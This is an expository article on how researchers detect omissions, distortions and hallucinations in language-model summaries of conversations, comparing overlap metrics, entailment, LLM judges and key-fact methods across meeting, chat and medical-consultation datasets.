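# Omission and distortion in language-model summaries of conversations: how they are detected

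## Conversation summaries and what can go wrong in them

A conversation summary is a short text that gives the main content of a conversation to someone who did not hear it or no longer remembers it well. Secretaries have long written them as minutes, and doctors as consultation notes. Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of them. One familiar product is the AI notetaker, which Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, describes as software or a device that records, transcribes and summarises conversations. Seconds after an hour-long video call, it can deliver a recap of the key points and a to-do list for everyone who took part.

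Conversation summaries are also used outside meetings. Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) note in *DIAL-SUMMER* that companies use summaries of customer calls to judge customer satisfaction and agent performance, and that doctors use summaries of consultations to save time. Feng, Feng and Qin (2021), in *A Survey on Dialogue Summarization*, give the example of a newcomer to a busy group chat who cannot read all the earlier messages. Few of these readers have time to return to the conversation itself, so omissions and errors in the summary are likely to go uncorrected.

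Researchers test summarising systems on similar kinds of conversation. Zhou, Li and colleagues assembled 1,800 English conversations, 300 of each of six types, for *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026). They measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

| Type of conversation | Average length (tokens) | Average number of speakers |
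|---|---|---|
| Everyday chats | 215 | 2.1 |
| Customer service | 266 | 2.0 |
| Medical consultations | 1,074 | 2.0 |
| Media interviews | 1,683 | 5.8 |
| Meetings | 10,261 | 8.1 |
| Film and television scripts | 12,868 | 19.2 |

The average meeting is nearly fifty times as long as the average chat, so a good result on chats says little about meetings.

### An example, and two ways to summarise it

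In an invented example, three colleagues at a software company meet to decide when to ship (release) a new version of their product. The meeting has six turns, each an uninterrupted stretch of speech by one speaker. In turn 1, Dana asks, "Can we ship on Friday?" In turn 2, Lee answers, "Only if the login bug is fixed. I'm worried about it." In turn 3, Sam says, "Customers are furious. Three cancelled this week." In turn 4, Lee says, "I could probably fix it by Thursday." In turn 5, Dana decides, "Good, then we ship Friday, but Sam signs off first." In turn 6, Sam says, "That's a relief."

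Suppose a language model then writes this summary: "The team will ship on Friday. Lee will fix the login bug by Thursday. Dana said customers had complained."

The summary reads well, and someone who missed the meeting would have no reason to doubt it. It is an abstractive summary, which means the model put the content into new words. Extractive summaries, the older kind, copy passages from the source (the conversation or its transcript). An extractive summary of the same meeting might consist of turns 4 and 5: "I could probably fix it by Thursday. Good, then we ship Friday, but Sam signs off first." Every word comes from the meeting, and the summary keeps both the "probably" and the sign-off, but the reader cannot tell who "I" is or what "it" refers to.

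Feng and colleagues describe the trade-off in similar terms. Extraction is more accurate and faithful, while abstraction is more concise and fluent. They consider extraction unsuitable for meetings because the information is scattered across many speakers and does not cohere when extracted. *Summarizing Speech* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that abstractive systems now dominate and that people tend to prefer abstractive summaries of speech. A copied passage can mislead because of what surrounds it or what is missing, but only a rewritten one can change what someone said.

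### Why conversations are harder to summarise than articles

A news article's writer has already put the material in order, and a sentence's position is a clue to its importance. Conversations lack this clue. *CADS* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024), a review that screened 1,262 papers on summarising conversations, points out that importance in a conversation emerges from the way ideas develop as people talk. In the example, the decision about Friday is spread over four turns. Dana raises it in turn 1, Lee attaches a condition in turn 2 and half meets it in turn 4, and Dana settles the matter in turn 5 while adding a second condition. In longer conversations, people may return to the same topic several times, repeating some things and adding others. *Taxonomy of Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2022) names this as an obstacle to choosing what to keep.

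People also hedge, correct themselves and change their minds. Kirstein and colleagues include a sample support call in which the agent asks whether the customer has tried a factory reset, then drops the idea because the customer is afraid of losing data. A summary that listed the reset as the agent's advice would be wrong about the call's outcome, even if it used only words from the call. Articles seldom pose this problem because their authors have normally removed the ideas they abandoned.

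Speakers leave much unsaid because they share background that an outsider lacks. In the example, nobody says that the three customers cancelled because of the login bug. A listener would probably assume so, and might be right, but a summary that stated it as fact would go beyond what was said.

A transcript of speech has no headings or paragraphs, may contain recognition errors, and usually drops intonation and emphasis. Sam's "That's a relief" looks the same in writing whether it was sincere or sarcastic. *Summarizing Speech* cites an experiment in which the summaries people wrote from audio were more selective and more factually consistent than those written from a transcript. Some errors in a summary may therefore come from information that was lost before the summariser received any text.

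The last difficulty is the change of narrator. Articles mostly use the third person, whereas speakers say "I", "you" and "it". A summariser has to replace each of these with the right name or thing, and can easily make mistakes. Jiaao Chen and Diyi Yang sorted the difficulties of summarising dialogue in *Multi-View Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Conversational Structure for Abstractive Dialogue Summarization* (2020), and found that the most frequent were references to people and things (33%) and changes of role or language (30%).

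A summary also needs more than the right names. *DialogSum* (2021), which introduced a collection of everyday dialogues with summaries, points out that a summary must report what speakers do with their words, such as explaining or agreeing, as well as what they say. Dana's turn 5 is a decision, and a good summary presents it as one. Ramnath and colleagues raise a related problem. When Sam says that three customers cancelled, the summariser must choose between "Sam said that three customers had cancelled" and "Three customers cancelled". The second version states as fact something that the summariser cannot know. This hardly matters in a casual chat, but it may matter a good deal between a bank and its client.

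### Omission, distortion and hallucination

An omission is content that is in the source and matters by some stated standard, but is missing from the summary. The standard is necessary because every summary is meant to leave things out. People disagree about whose standard should apply, but in most offices two of the facts missing from the example would count as omissions: Sam must sign off before the release, and three customers cancelled this week. The summary also leaves out Lee's worry and Sam's relief, but opinions would differ more about whether those count.

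Omissions are hard to check because missing information leaves no words in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. A summary can leave out a decision, a qualification, a quantity or a condition even when the source supports everything in it. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) report in *OmitEHR* that evaluations now find omissions of clinically important information to be the most common failure in model-written summaries of medical records. Medical records are not conversations, so this finding applies to conversation summaries only by analogy.

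A distortion is content that derives from the source but misstates it. The example has three. The summary attributes Sam's comment about the customers to Dana. It turns Lee's "I could probably fix it" into a promise. It also softens the tone by saying that the customers "had complained", when the transcript calls them "furious". Each distortion appears in the summary's text, so a checker can compare it with the transcript. Researchers have made much more detailed lists of such errors, but most of the entries are variations on this pattern.

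A hallucination is content in the summary that the source does not support at all. The example summary contains none, but a fourth sentence, "Lee will call the three customers on Monday", would be one, since nobody in the meeting proposed that.

Researchers often use these terms more loosely than the definitions above. In *CADS*, Kirstein and colleagues show a chat about a meeting planned for the next day, with a summary that places the meeting "yesterday" and also reports a finished marketing strategy. They call the wrong date an intrinsic error and the invented strategy an extrinsic one. *What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) classifies both kinds as hallucination, and Ramnath and colleagues likewise count a wrongly named speaker as a hallucination. A published hallucination rate may therefore consist largely of distortions as defined above.

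The line between omission and distortion is not always sharp either. The summary omitted the word "probably", but the resulting sentence is stronger than what Lee said, so the error belongs with the distortions. The missing sign-off is harder to classify. Dana did say "we ship Friday", which supports the summary's first sentence, but without the sign-off condition that sentence sounds firmer than the decision was. A reviewer could reasonably record an omission and also mark the sentence as misleading.

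### The basic tools

Most automatic checks build on one of four ideas. Two of them involve comparing the summary under evaluation, called the candidate, with a reference summary, which is usually written by a person and serves as the answer key.

The oldest of the four in common use is word overlap. Chin-Yew Lin's *ROUGE* (2004) counts the words and word sequences that the two summaries share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order. Papers usually report an F1 score, which combines the share of the reference's words found in the candidate (recall) with the share of the candidate's words found in the reference (precision). A summary can score high despite a factual error. If the reference is identical to the example summary except that it correctly has "Sam said" in place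 of "Dana said", 18 of the 19 words in each text match and ROUGE-1 is about 95%, although one sentence in three names the wrong person. A correct summary that uses different words scores low, especially because, as *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (2022) observes, there is usually only one reference to match.

Similarity scores try to repair the second failure. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, give the example of the reference "people like foreign cars". Two older overlap scores prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", which has the right meaning and the wrong words. BERTScore uses a language model to turn every token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. With the reference tokens written as vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$, the candidate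 tokens as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$, and $|x|$ for the number of reference tokens, recall is

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \; \mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j .$$

The product $\mathbf{x}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, at most 1. Precision is calculated the same way but starting from the candidate's tokens, and F1 again combines precision and recall. Zhang and colleagues found that the score agreed with human judgments better than overlap did, but they validated it on machine translation and image captions, which are rather different from meeting summaries.

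Kirstein and colleagues had four graduate students mark the errors in five models' summaries of 35 meetings, then correlated the marks with both scores. For one of those models, ROUGE-1 fell when information was missing (a correlation of −0.40) but hardly changed with wrong attributions (−0.07) or hallucinations (0.05). BERTScore correlated weakly with all three (−0.16, 0.09 and 0.10). ROUGE-1 also failed to track how serious the missing information was (0.07). These figures are imprecise because they rest on 35 summaries, and they come from a model far weaker than current ones. Better summarisers would not fix the problem, though, because it comes from how the scores work.

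The third idea is entailment. One text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if someone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Trained programs estimate how probable this is. To detect unsupported content, the program takes the conversation as the premise and a summary sentence as the hypothesis. "Dana said customers had complained" should fail this test. Karkehabadi and colleagues describe the reverse arrangement, with the summary as the premise and a fact from the source as the hypothesis. "Sam must sign off before the release" does not follow from the example summary, which reveals the omission. This method can only detect the omission of a fact that someone has already thought to test.

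The fourth tool is the LLM judge, a language model instructed to evaluate another model's output. Ramnath and colleagues, for instance, gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a conversation, its summary and the definition of an error with a few examples, and asked whether each summary sentence contained that error. An LLM judge needs no reference summary, and users can give it any criterion they can put into words. But its verdicts are also model output, and Zhou and colleagues list instability and coarseness among the known faults of such evaluators.

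A single overall quality score cannot show what a summary lost, because a high result on one measure can offset a low result on another, and the score does not identify the missing content. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the conversations supported 96.3% of the statements in GPT-4o's summaries, but the summaries conveyed only 59.6% of the key facts. Averaging the two figures to 78% would have hidden this gap.

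## What counts as an omission

The number of omissions in a summary depends on which details are considered important enough to include. The summary of the shipping meeting leaves out Sam's sign-off, the three cancellations, Lee's worry and Sam's relief, which can count as four omissions, one or none.

### Content that a reference summary contains

By the simplest standard, an omission is anything that a reference summary contains and the candidate summary lacks. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (Zou, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition for a dataset called OLDS. The researchers took five existing collections of online chats, everyday dialogues, email threads, meetings and customer-service exchanges, all with human-written summaries, and generated further summaries with six language models of the time. A program then labelled the turns whose content each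 candidate had omitted.

The program begins by matching the reference to the conversation. It picks the turn that raises the ROUGE score against the reference the most, then the turn that adds most to that, and so on. This greedy search yields a set of turns, $G$, that accounts for the reference as well as word overlap allows. For each turn $u$ in $G$, the program lists the words that the turn shares with the reference, $W_G^u$, and the words that it shares with the candidate, $W_C^u$. It ignores capitals, word endings and common function words such as "the". The lost words are those on the reference's list but not on the candidate's:

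$$W^u = \{\,w \mid w \in W_G^u,\; w \notin W_C^u\,\}$$

The program labels a turn as omitted if it has at least one lost word. It then drops any turn whose lost words another labelled turn already covers. The remaining turns form the set of omitted turns, $O$.

In the main example, Adam and Karen chat about someone called May. According to the reference, both worry that May suffers from depression, and Karen will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice. According to the candidate, May is depressed but does not want to see a specialist, as Karen suggested, and Karen will call her friend for advice. Three of the reference's words, "Adam", "worried" and "psychologist", are missing from the candidate. The program traces "Adam" and "worried" to turn 3, where Adam admits to worrying about May, and "psychologist" to turn 15, where Karen mentions the friend. Because the candidate does use the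 word "friend" from turn 15, the program has to compare words as well as turns to detect that the friend's profession is missing.

The example also shows that this standard cannot detect the omission of a fact that the reference leaves out. If the candidate had dropped May's refusal to see a specialist, its labels would have stayed the same, because the reference does not mention the refusal. Similarly, if the reference for the shipping meeting had left out Sam's sign-off, no candidate could lose a point for omitting it.

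From the labels, Zou and colleagues calculate an omission rate, the share of the matched words that the candidate lost:

$$\text{omission rate} = \frac{\sum_{u \in O} |W^u|}{\sum_{u \in G} |W_G^u|}$$

The results are for summarising models from 2017 to 2020. At least 70% of the summaries by pre-trained models (those trained on large amounts of text before being trained to summarise) contained an omission. For meetings and customer service, the share was close to 90%. The omitted turns came from all parts of the conversations, and no position was clearly more prone to omission than another.

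Outside a test set there is usually no reference summary, so Zou and colleagues also trained detectors to find omitted turns using only the conversation and the candidate summary. The best F1 scores, calculated over turns instead of words, ranged from 41% on meetings to 51% on emails. Meetings were hardest partly because only 8% of their turns were labeled as omitted, compared with 25% in the emails. Omissions were also harder to detect in better summaries. On the chats, one detector scored 56% on a weak model's summaries but 38% on those from BART-large, one of the strongest models in the set.

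Identifying the omitted turns improved rewriting considerably. Zou and colleagues trained models to revise a candidate summary using input that separated the turns it had omitted from the rest of the conversation. With the omitted turns marked, the small model T5-small produced better summaries of chats and everyday dialogues than BART-large did without the marking. The test favored the rewriting models because the omission labels came from the same reference summaries those models were learning to reproduce. A real detector would also make mistakes, and wrongly flagged turns harmed the rewriting more than missed ones.

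Three annotators checked 1,000 sets of automatic labels, 200 from each collection, and accepted 95.4% on average. But they could see the program's labels, and their job was to confirm differences between the candidate and the reference. The figure therefore supports the matching procedure, but it doesn't show that the reference was the right standard for judging omissions.

Word matching can also count a paraphrase as an omission. Suppose the reference for the shipping meeting contains "Three customers cancelled this week" and a candidate contains "Three clients left this week". Sam's turn shares four content words with the reference (three, customers, cancelled, week) and two with the candidate (three, week). The omission rate for that sentence is 2/4, or 50%, although the candidate omits nothing.

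A worked example in the appendix to the OLDS paper contains several errors of this kind. In a group chat, Hector cancels a party because Yuri's rabbit has died. The reference describes Yuri as "devastated", where Hector wrote "really upset". The program finds "devastated" in another turn, where a friend called Niamh recalls the death of an earlier rabbit, so it labels Niamh's turn as omitted and leaves Hector's unlabelled. It counts "call" as a lost word in Ashley's question about whether to call Yuri, because in the reference Hector has to "call off" the party. It also counts "Yuri" as lost, although the candidate begins with "Yuri's rabbit". The final labels give an omission rate of 7/24, or 29%. Six of the 24 words are Hector's name, counted once for each matched turn he wrote. Some of the labelled turns contain content that was lost, such as the cancelled party, which may be why annotators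 accepted so many label sets. The rate is a much less trustworthy measure of how much content a summary lost than one would expect from the acceptance figure.

### Unmentioned turns and missing details

A checker doesn't need a reference if it requires the summary to cover everything. Ramnath and colleagues define two such errors. A summary has a "missed turn" error if it leaves out a turn entirely, unless that turn contains only a greeting. It has a "missed conversation" error if it leaves out any detail. In their example, an assistant proposes a recipe with roasted beets and potato salad. A summary that mentions the beets but not the potato salad has a missed conversation error, but no missed turn error because it acknowledges the turn.

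Annotators applied both definitions to the same 192 summaries of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. The conversations had between 4 and 20 turns. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries, and Ramnath and colleagues had told it to be concise but to include all the key topics. The annotators found missed turns in 57 summaries (29.7%) and missing details in 141 (73.4%).

Ramnath and colleagues called the detail standard unrealistic and did not test LLM judges on it. They also considered asking whether a summary included everything necessary, but decided the answer would depend entirely on the user or the annotator. They left intermediate definitions to later work.

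The turn standard is more lenient, but it can count a trivial omission and miss an important one. In the shipping example, the summary covers turn 5 because it reports the decision to ship on Friday, so leaving out Sam's sign-off does not count as an omission. The only omission counted is turn 6, where Sam says "That's a relief." The detail standard would count both omissions, but would give them equal weight.

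Both standards become harder to meet as conversations get longer. A one-page summary of a two-hour meeting cannot acknowledge every turn, as a summary of a four-turn exchange easily can. The 29.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about meetings. Findings about where omissions occur may not generalize either. Ramnath and colleagues found that missed turns came mostly from the middle of the conversation, while Zou and colleagues found no such pattern. The two studies used different conversations, models and definitions, so their results need not conflict.

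### Facts that would change a decision

Another approach is to ask whether the missing fact would change the reader's decision. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to summaries of what patients report in medical consultations. Doctors use these summaries to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that might explain the symptoms. A fact's importance depends on its bearing on that list.

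One system uses GPT-4 for every step. The model extracts short facts from the conversation and marks those missing from the summary. It also lists up to ten possible diagnoses and rates each fact by its importance to them. The summary loses 1 point for each omitted fact that is critical, 0.5 for each that is important and 0.1 for any other.

These grades favour the likeliest diagnoses, so a further calculation protects clues to rare ones. GPT-4 groups the facts that support or refute each diagnosis, then divides each group by the bodily process that the facts point to, such as inflammation. A fact in a subgroup of $|S|$ facts has a uniqueness score of $1/|S|$. One of four signs of inflammation scores 0.25, because a doctor could still infer the inflammation from the other three. A fact that stands alone scores 1. Schumacher and colleagues give the example of a patient who eats iceberg lettuce,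 which is normally trivial but could be the only clue to a Listeria infection. The penalty for an omitted fact $f$ is the largest of its importance score $i_f$ and its uniqueness scores $u_f^0, \dots, u_f^k$, and the penalties add up to a score for the whole summary:

$$\sum_{f \,\in\, \text{omissions}} \max\left(i_f, u_f^0, \dots, u_f^k\right)$$

One of Schumacher and colleagues' patients, Stephanie, is 49 and complains of tiredness and dizziness. GPT-4's summary of her consultation left out five facts. The penalty was 1 point for omitting her low haemoglobin, 0.5 for her slightly reduced heart function, and 0.1 each for a trip to Vermont, two cheeseburgers eaten on the way and the absence of breathlessness, for a total of 1.8. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the Vermont trip might be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease. But the penalty would reflect this only if GPT-4 listed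 Lyme disease as a possible diagnosis, so gaps in the simulated diagnosis also affect the score. The largest penalty, for haemoglobin, is a separate problem because the summary prompt told the model to leave out laboratory results.

Adding up the penalties can also undermine the weights, because several minor omissions can outweigh a critical one. Schumacher and colleagues compare two summaries to show that the weighting is sensible. The first omits one critical fact, the swelling in a patient's ankles. The second omits five lesser facts about a patient called Martha, including her workload and a hiking trip. They consider the critical omission worse, but their formula gives it a penalty of 1 point and the five lesser omissions a total penalty of 1.7.

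The weights also did not change how the eight summarising models in the study ranked. The average number of omitted facts ranged from 3.72 for GPT-4 to 9.82 for Llama 2 70B. Each model's average penalty divided by its average number of omissions was between 0.62 and 0.66 points per omitted fact, so the better models left out fewer facts, but the facts they left out were about as important. The weights are more useful for showing readers which omissions in a particular summary matter most.

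Three doctors reviewed 330 of the facts. They agreed with 80% of GPT-4's judgments about whether the summary omitted a fact, and with 89.3% of its importance grades. The second figure probably overstates their agreement, because the doctors saw GPT-4's importance grades and changed only those they thought wrong. On a separate set of 51 facts, all three doctors gave the same importance grade to 78.4%.

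Much of the disagreement between GPT-4 and the doctor over omissions came from a strict rule that counts a fact as omitted if any part of it is missing, even the word "severe" in "severe pain". In 35 of the roughly 66 disagreements, GPT-4 called a fact omitted and the doctor called it partly included. One summary mentioned Martha's low-sodium diet but not the potato snacks and soft pretzels she was resisting, and lost 0.5 points for it.

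The choice of standard can change what a researcher concludes about other measures. In OLDS, the omission rate had a moderate negative correlation with ROUGE-1, between −0.41 and −0.57 depending on the collection, which suggests that ROUGE is a fairly good indicator of omissions. For GPT-4's summaries, Schumacher and colleagues found no significant correlation between ROUGE and either the number or the weight of omissions. The two studies used different summarisers, which may explain part of the difference. But the OLDS omission rate and ROUGE both count words shared with the same reference, so some correlation between them is unsurprising.

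### Severity on a written rubric

Doctors use notes for more than diagnosis, so a missing allergy may matter even if it has no bearing on the diagnosis. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a broader measure of importance. The paper studies AI scribes, which are programs that draft medical notes from consultations. Its rubric grades each error by the consequences for the patient or for the next clinician who reads the note.

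An error is critical if a competent doctor would plausibly do something different because of it, or if it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk. Otherwise, it is supporting if it materially weakens the note as a record, and peripheral if it does not. A grader who cannot decide between two grades chooses the lower. In the rubric's examples, a missing drug allergy is critical, as is a missing warning about symptoms that should bring the patient back. The patient's occupation is supporting if nothing immediate depends on it, and small talk is peripheral. By the same criteria, the lost sign-off in the shipping example would be critical, since someone might release the software without it, and Sam's relief would be peripheral.

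A rubric is useful only if different graders reach similar grades with it. Fox and colleagues measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Without the rubric, two language models graded 171 items and agreed on 66%, but kappa was only 0.177, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 59% agreement. The disagreement was mostly in one direction. One model called 52 items supporting, and the other called 37 of those critical. With the rubric, two models graded 683 items and kappa rose to 0.662.

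The rubric explains only part of the rise, because the graders and the items also changed. The first two graders were successive generations of one model family, while the second two came from different families. Fox and colleagues disclose these changes and report a closer comparison. Graders using the rubric reached a kappa of 0.50 to 0.56 on matched items in the original, harder design, still much higher than 0.177. Pairs of doctors in the study by Schumacher and colleagues reached 0.62 to 0.68 when judging the importance of facts.

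Agreement between models does not make their grades correct, since the same text may lead both to the same mistake. The human evidence is encouraging but small. A clinician with no other part in the study graded 12 findings from a companion study without seeing the rubric-based grades. The clinician matched nine of those grades exactly and was one grade away on the other three. A physician co-author matched 16 of 20 other findings and never differed by more than one grade.

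The rubric is less helpful for deciding what a summary may leave out. Of 613 facts that Fox and colleagues graded for their tests, 166 were critical, 393 supporting and only 54 peripheral. This is partly because the facts came from lists of things worth recording, but also because almost any detail from a consultation makes the record a little more complete and so passes the third question. The rubric also led graders to rate more items critical, with one model family going from 51% to 64% on a set of 472. An omission count that includes supporting facts will therefore be high for any concise note, and a count of critical omissions depends on how readily the grader decides that a fact could change treatment.

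### Importance learned from past summaries

Researchers can try to infer what matters from what professionals have chosen to include, instead of writing it down themselves. Lin and colleagues did this with their detector OmitEHR, which works on hospital records, not dialogue.

Lin and colleagues collected records of 5,000 hospital admissions from one academic medical centre, along with the clinician's account of each stay from the discharge summary. They used GPT-5-mini to compare each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records with the clinician's account, and it classified 5.9% as directly included, 30.5% as indirectly related and 63.5% as unrelated. They then trained a smaller model to predict, from a sentence and its context, whether a clinician would include its content. To check a new summary, OmitEHR takes the 100 sentences with the highest predicted probability and uses an LLM judge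 to identify the ones the summary fails to cover, which are the candidate omissions.

Two clinicians reviewed each system's ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 admissions, without knowing which system had produced which candidate. The comparison system used GPT-5-mini to score the importance of every sentence.

| Candidate omissions confirmed, out of 250 | OmitEHR | Importance scored by GPT-5-mini |
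|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| By both clinicians | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |

Learned importance came closer to the clinicians' views than the model's own estimate did. The table also shows that the two clinicians often disagreed with each other. Of the 141 OmitEHR candidates that at least one of them accepted as a meaningful omission, the other rejected 70, although both had the full record and the same summary. One expert reviewer's omission count could therefore be quite different from another's.

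Lin and colleagues acknowledge limits to the review. Each candidate came with a short model-written explanation of its context, which may have swayed the clinicians. There were no decoys, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have accepted a sentence that was unimportant or already covered. The review also measured only how many flagged sentences were real omissions. Finding out how many omissions OmitEHR missed would have meant reading about 580 sentences per admission.

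A more basic problem is that a model trained on past summaries learns to treat whatever they usually omit as unimportant. If clinicians at the hospital routinely left out patients' living situations, OmitEHR would rank that information low and rarely flag its absence. The same method could in principle work for meetings or customer calls, but it would need thousands of transcripts paired with careful human summaries, and few organisations are likely to have kept both.

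### Whether human summaries can serve as the key

OLDS uses human-written summaries as an answer key, and OmitEHR uses them as training material, but these summaries have faults too. OLDS takes its chats from SAMSum, and *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) reports factual errors in 17% of SAMSum's reference summaries. Only one annotator summarized each conversation, and nobody checked the summary. In the rabbit example, which comes from SAMSum, the reference summary uses "him" for Yuri, although Hector had written "she".

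Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench. PriMock57 contains British mock consultations with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench contains simulated American consultations. A language model compared each note with its transcript and listed the discrepancies, calling them material if they could change the patient's care or someone's understanding of the patient. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

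| Material discrepancies | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing from the note | 310 | 185 |
| Error | 139 | 57 |
| Statement without support in the transcript | 60 | 42 |
| Tentative statement made definite | 57 | 36 |
| Total | 566 | 320 |

The finding that all 98 notes failed needs qualifying. A single model audited the notes, to a strict standard. Fox and colleagues then had the notes repaired, more than once where necessary, but 17 still failed the strictest checks. The PriMock57 notes are brief by design, which inflates the number of missing facts, and Fox and colleagues accept that a concise note may leave out things the patient said. Whether the 495 missing facts are faults therefore depends on how important they are, which the reference was supposed to establish. Fox and colleagues also build commercial evaluation tools, so they have an interest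 in showing that the usual reference is poor.

The errors are harder to excuse than the omissions, because a short note can still be accurate. If the audit is right about them, PriMock57 notes average 2.6 material errors each and ACI-Bench notes 1.3, not counting missing facts, unsupported statements and lost hedges. In one case of a lost hedge, a doctor told a patient, "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), and the reference note recorded a definite diagnosis. A candidate note that kept the doctor's "I think" would be more accurate than the reference but could score lower for it.

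Some researchers no longer treat the human-written note as the standard for identifying omissions. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), five general practitioners listened to recordings of mock consultations and corrected five notes for each. Four of the notes came from models and one from the consulting doctor, but the practitioners did not know that any were written by a human. They marked as omissions any medical facts that a note should have recorded but did not. The human note was therefore judged in the same way as the others, though each practitioner had to decide what a note should include. In *Consultation Checklists* (2022), three clinicians compared generated notes with a checklist for each consultation. They also went back to the recordings so that the researchers could measure how often gaps or mistakes in the checklist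 had misled the clinicians.

Fox and colleagues used a language model to list, from the transcript, the facts that a complete note should contain, with a supporting quotation for each. Three further model calls checked the list. They tested the method on 27 invented consultations for which people had already written such lists, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts in them. Across the full set of 30 consultations, it also found 13 important facts that were missing from the human-written lists.

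However, the model's lists were much longer, averaging 42.4 required facts per consultation, compared with 24.1 in the human lists. A note that conveyed 20 facts found on both lists would cover 83% of an average human list but only 47% of an average extracted one. Fox and colleagues therefore had a model separate the core facts, without which a competent clinician would consider the note deficient, from the contextual ones. This reduced the average to 24.8 for PriMock57 and 29.0 for ACI-Bench, but it also meant that a language model was again deciding which facts matter.

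## Measuring how much important content a summary keeps

To measure how much important content a summary keeps, a checker starts with a list of the facts that matter, looks for each one in the summary and reports the share it finds. This share depends on how much information each listed fact contains, how strictly the checker matches facts to the summary and how long the summary is.

### From the Pyramid method to key facts

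*Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries* (Passonneau and Nenkova, 2003) proposed scoring a summary of any length against a weighted list of content units. Passonneau and Nenkova published the idea as the Pyramid method the following year. A content unit is a piece of meaning, regardless of its wording. Several people summarise the same text, and a unit's weight is the number of their summaries that contain it. Usually a few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one, so a diagram of the units sorted by weight looks like a pyramid.

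Suppose four colleagues each summarise the shipping meeting. All four mention the Friday release, three mention Sam's sign-off, two mention the cancellations and one mentions Lee's worry, so these content units have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The Pyramid score divides the total weight of the units in a candidate summary by the highest total possible with the same number of units. A candidate that mentions the release and the cancellations has a total of 6, and the highest possible total for two units is 7, so it scores 6/7, or 86%. A candidate that mentions only the release scores 4/4, or 100%, even though it leaves out the sign-off. The score measures how well the writer chose which units to include, given their number, but not how much of the content the summary keeps.

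The weights also allow for differences of opinion about what to include. *The Pyramid Method*, a later journal article by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good. If one colleague mentions Lee's worry and another mentions Sam's relief, both units have a weight of 1, and a candidate summary scores the same for including either. The method is labour-intensive because it needs several human summaries of every text and people to find the units in them.

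Recent methods save this labour by using a single list of key facts and having a language model do the matching. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) defines a key fact as a concise sentence that conveys one key piece of information and mentions at most two or three people or things. People supply the list where possible, and otherwise a language model extracts it. An LLM judge then receives the key facts and the summary with numbered sentences. For each key fact, the judge decides whether a reader could infer it from the summary and, if so, lists every sentence that supports it.

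Let $K$ be the set of key facts, $S$ the set of summary sentences and $E$ the set of matches $(k, s)$ between them. The two measures are

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|\{k \mid (k,s) \in E\}|}{|K|}, \qquad \text{conciseness} = \frac{|\{s \mid (k,s) \in E\}|}{|S|}.$$

Completeness is the share of key facts that at least one summary sentence conveys. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that convey at least one key fact. In an example from Song and colleagues, two sentences of a three-sentence summary convey three of the four key facts, so its completeness is 75% and its conciseness is 67%.

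They tested the method on 2,500 summaries of news articles, for which people had already listed the key facts and marked the ones each summary conveyed. With GPT-4 as judge and the human key facts, the completeness scores correlated with the human scores at 0.69, compared with 0.48 for ROUGE-1 and 0.46 for BERTScore. With key facts extracted by GPT-4, the correlation fell to 0.57. Only the list had changed, so the drop roughly indicates how much agreement with human scores is lost when a model writes the list. The choice of judge mattered even more. With the human key facts, the correlation ranged from 0.09 for Phi-2, a small model, to 0.76 for Llama 3 70B.

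*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to conversations. It covers nine kinds of text, including four kinds of conversation: bookings, everyday dialogues, interviews and meetings. GPT-4-turbo drafted the key facts, and three other models filtered them by majority vote. Human annotators then judged whether each of the remaining 2,673 facts was significant, correct and relevant, and kept 2,509 (94%). They could remove facts but not add any, so the final list omits anything GPT-4-turbo overlooked.

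People also did the matching, judging 101,013 pairs of key facts and summary sentences. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was about 0.7 for bookings and everyday dialogues but about 0.55 for interviews and meetings. The nine summarising models had an average completeness of 56.0% on short conversations and 44.8% on long ones. GPT-4-turbo did best, with 76.3% and 64.5%. These figures may not be typical, because Lee and colleagues selected texts that had caused at least one of the models to hallucinate.

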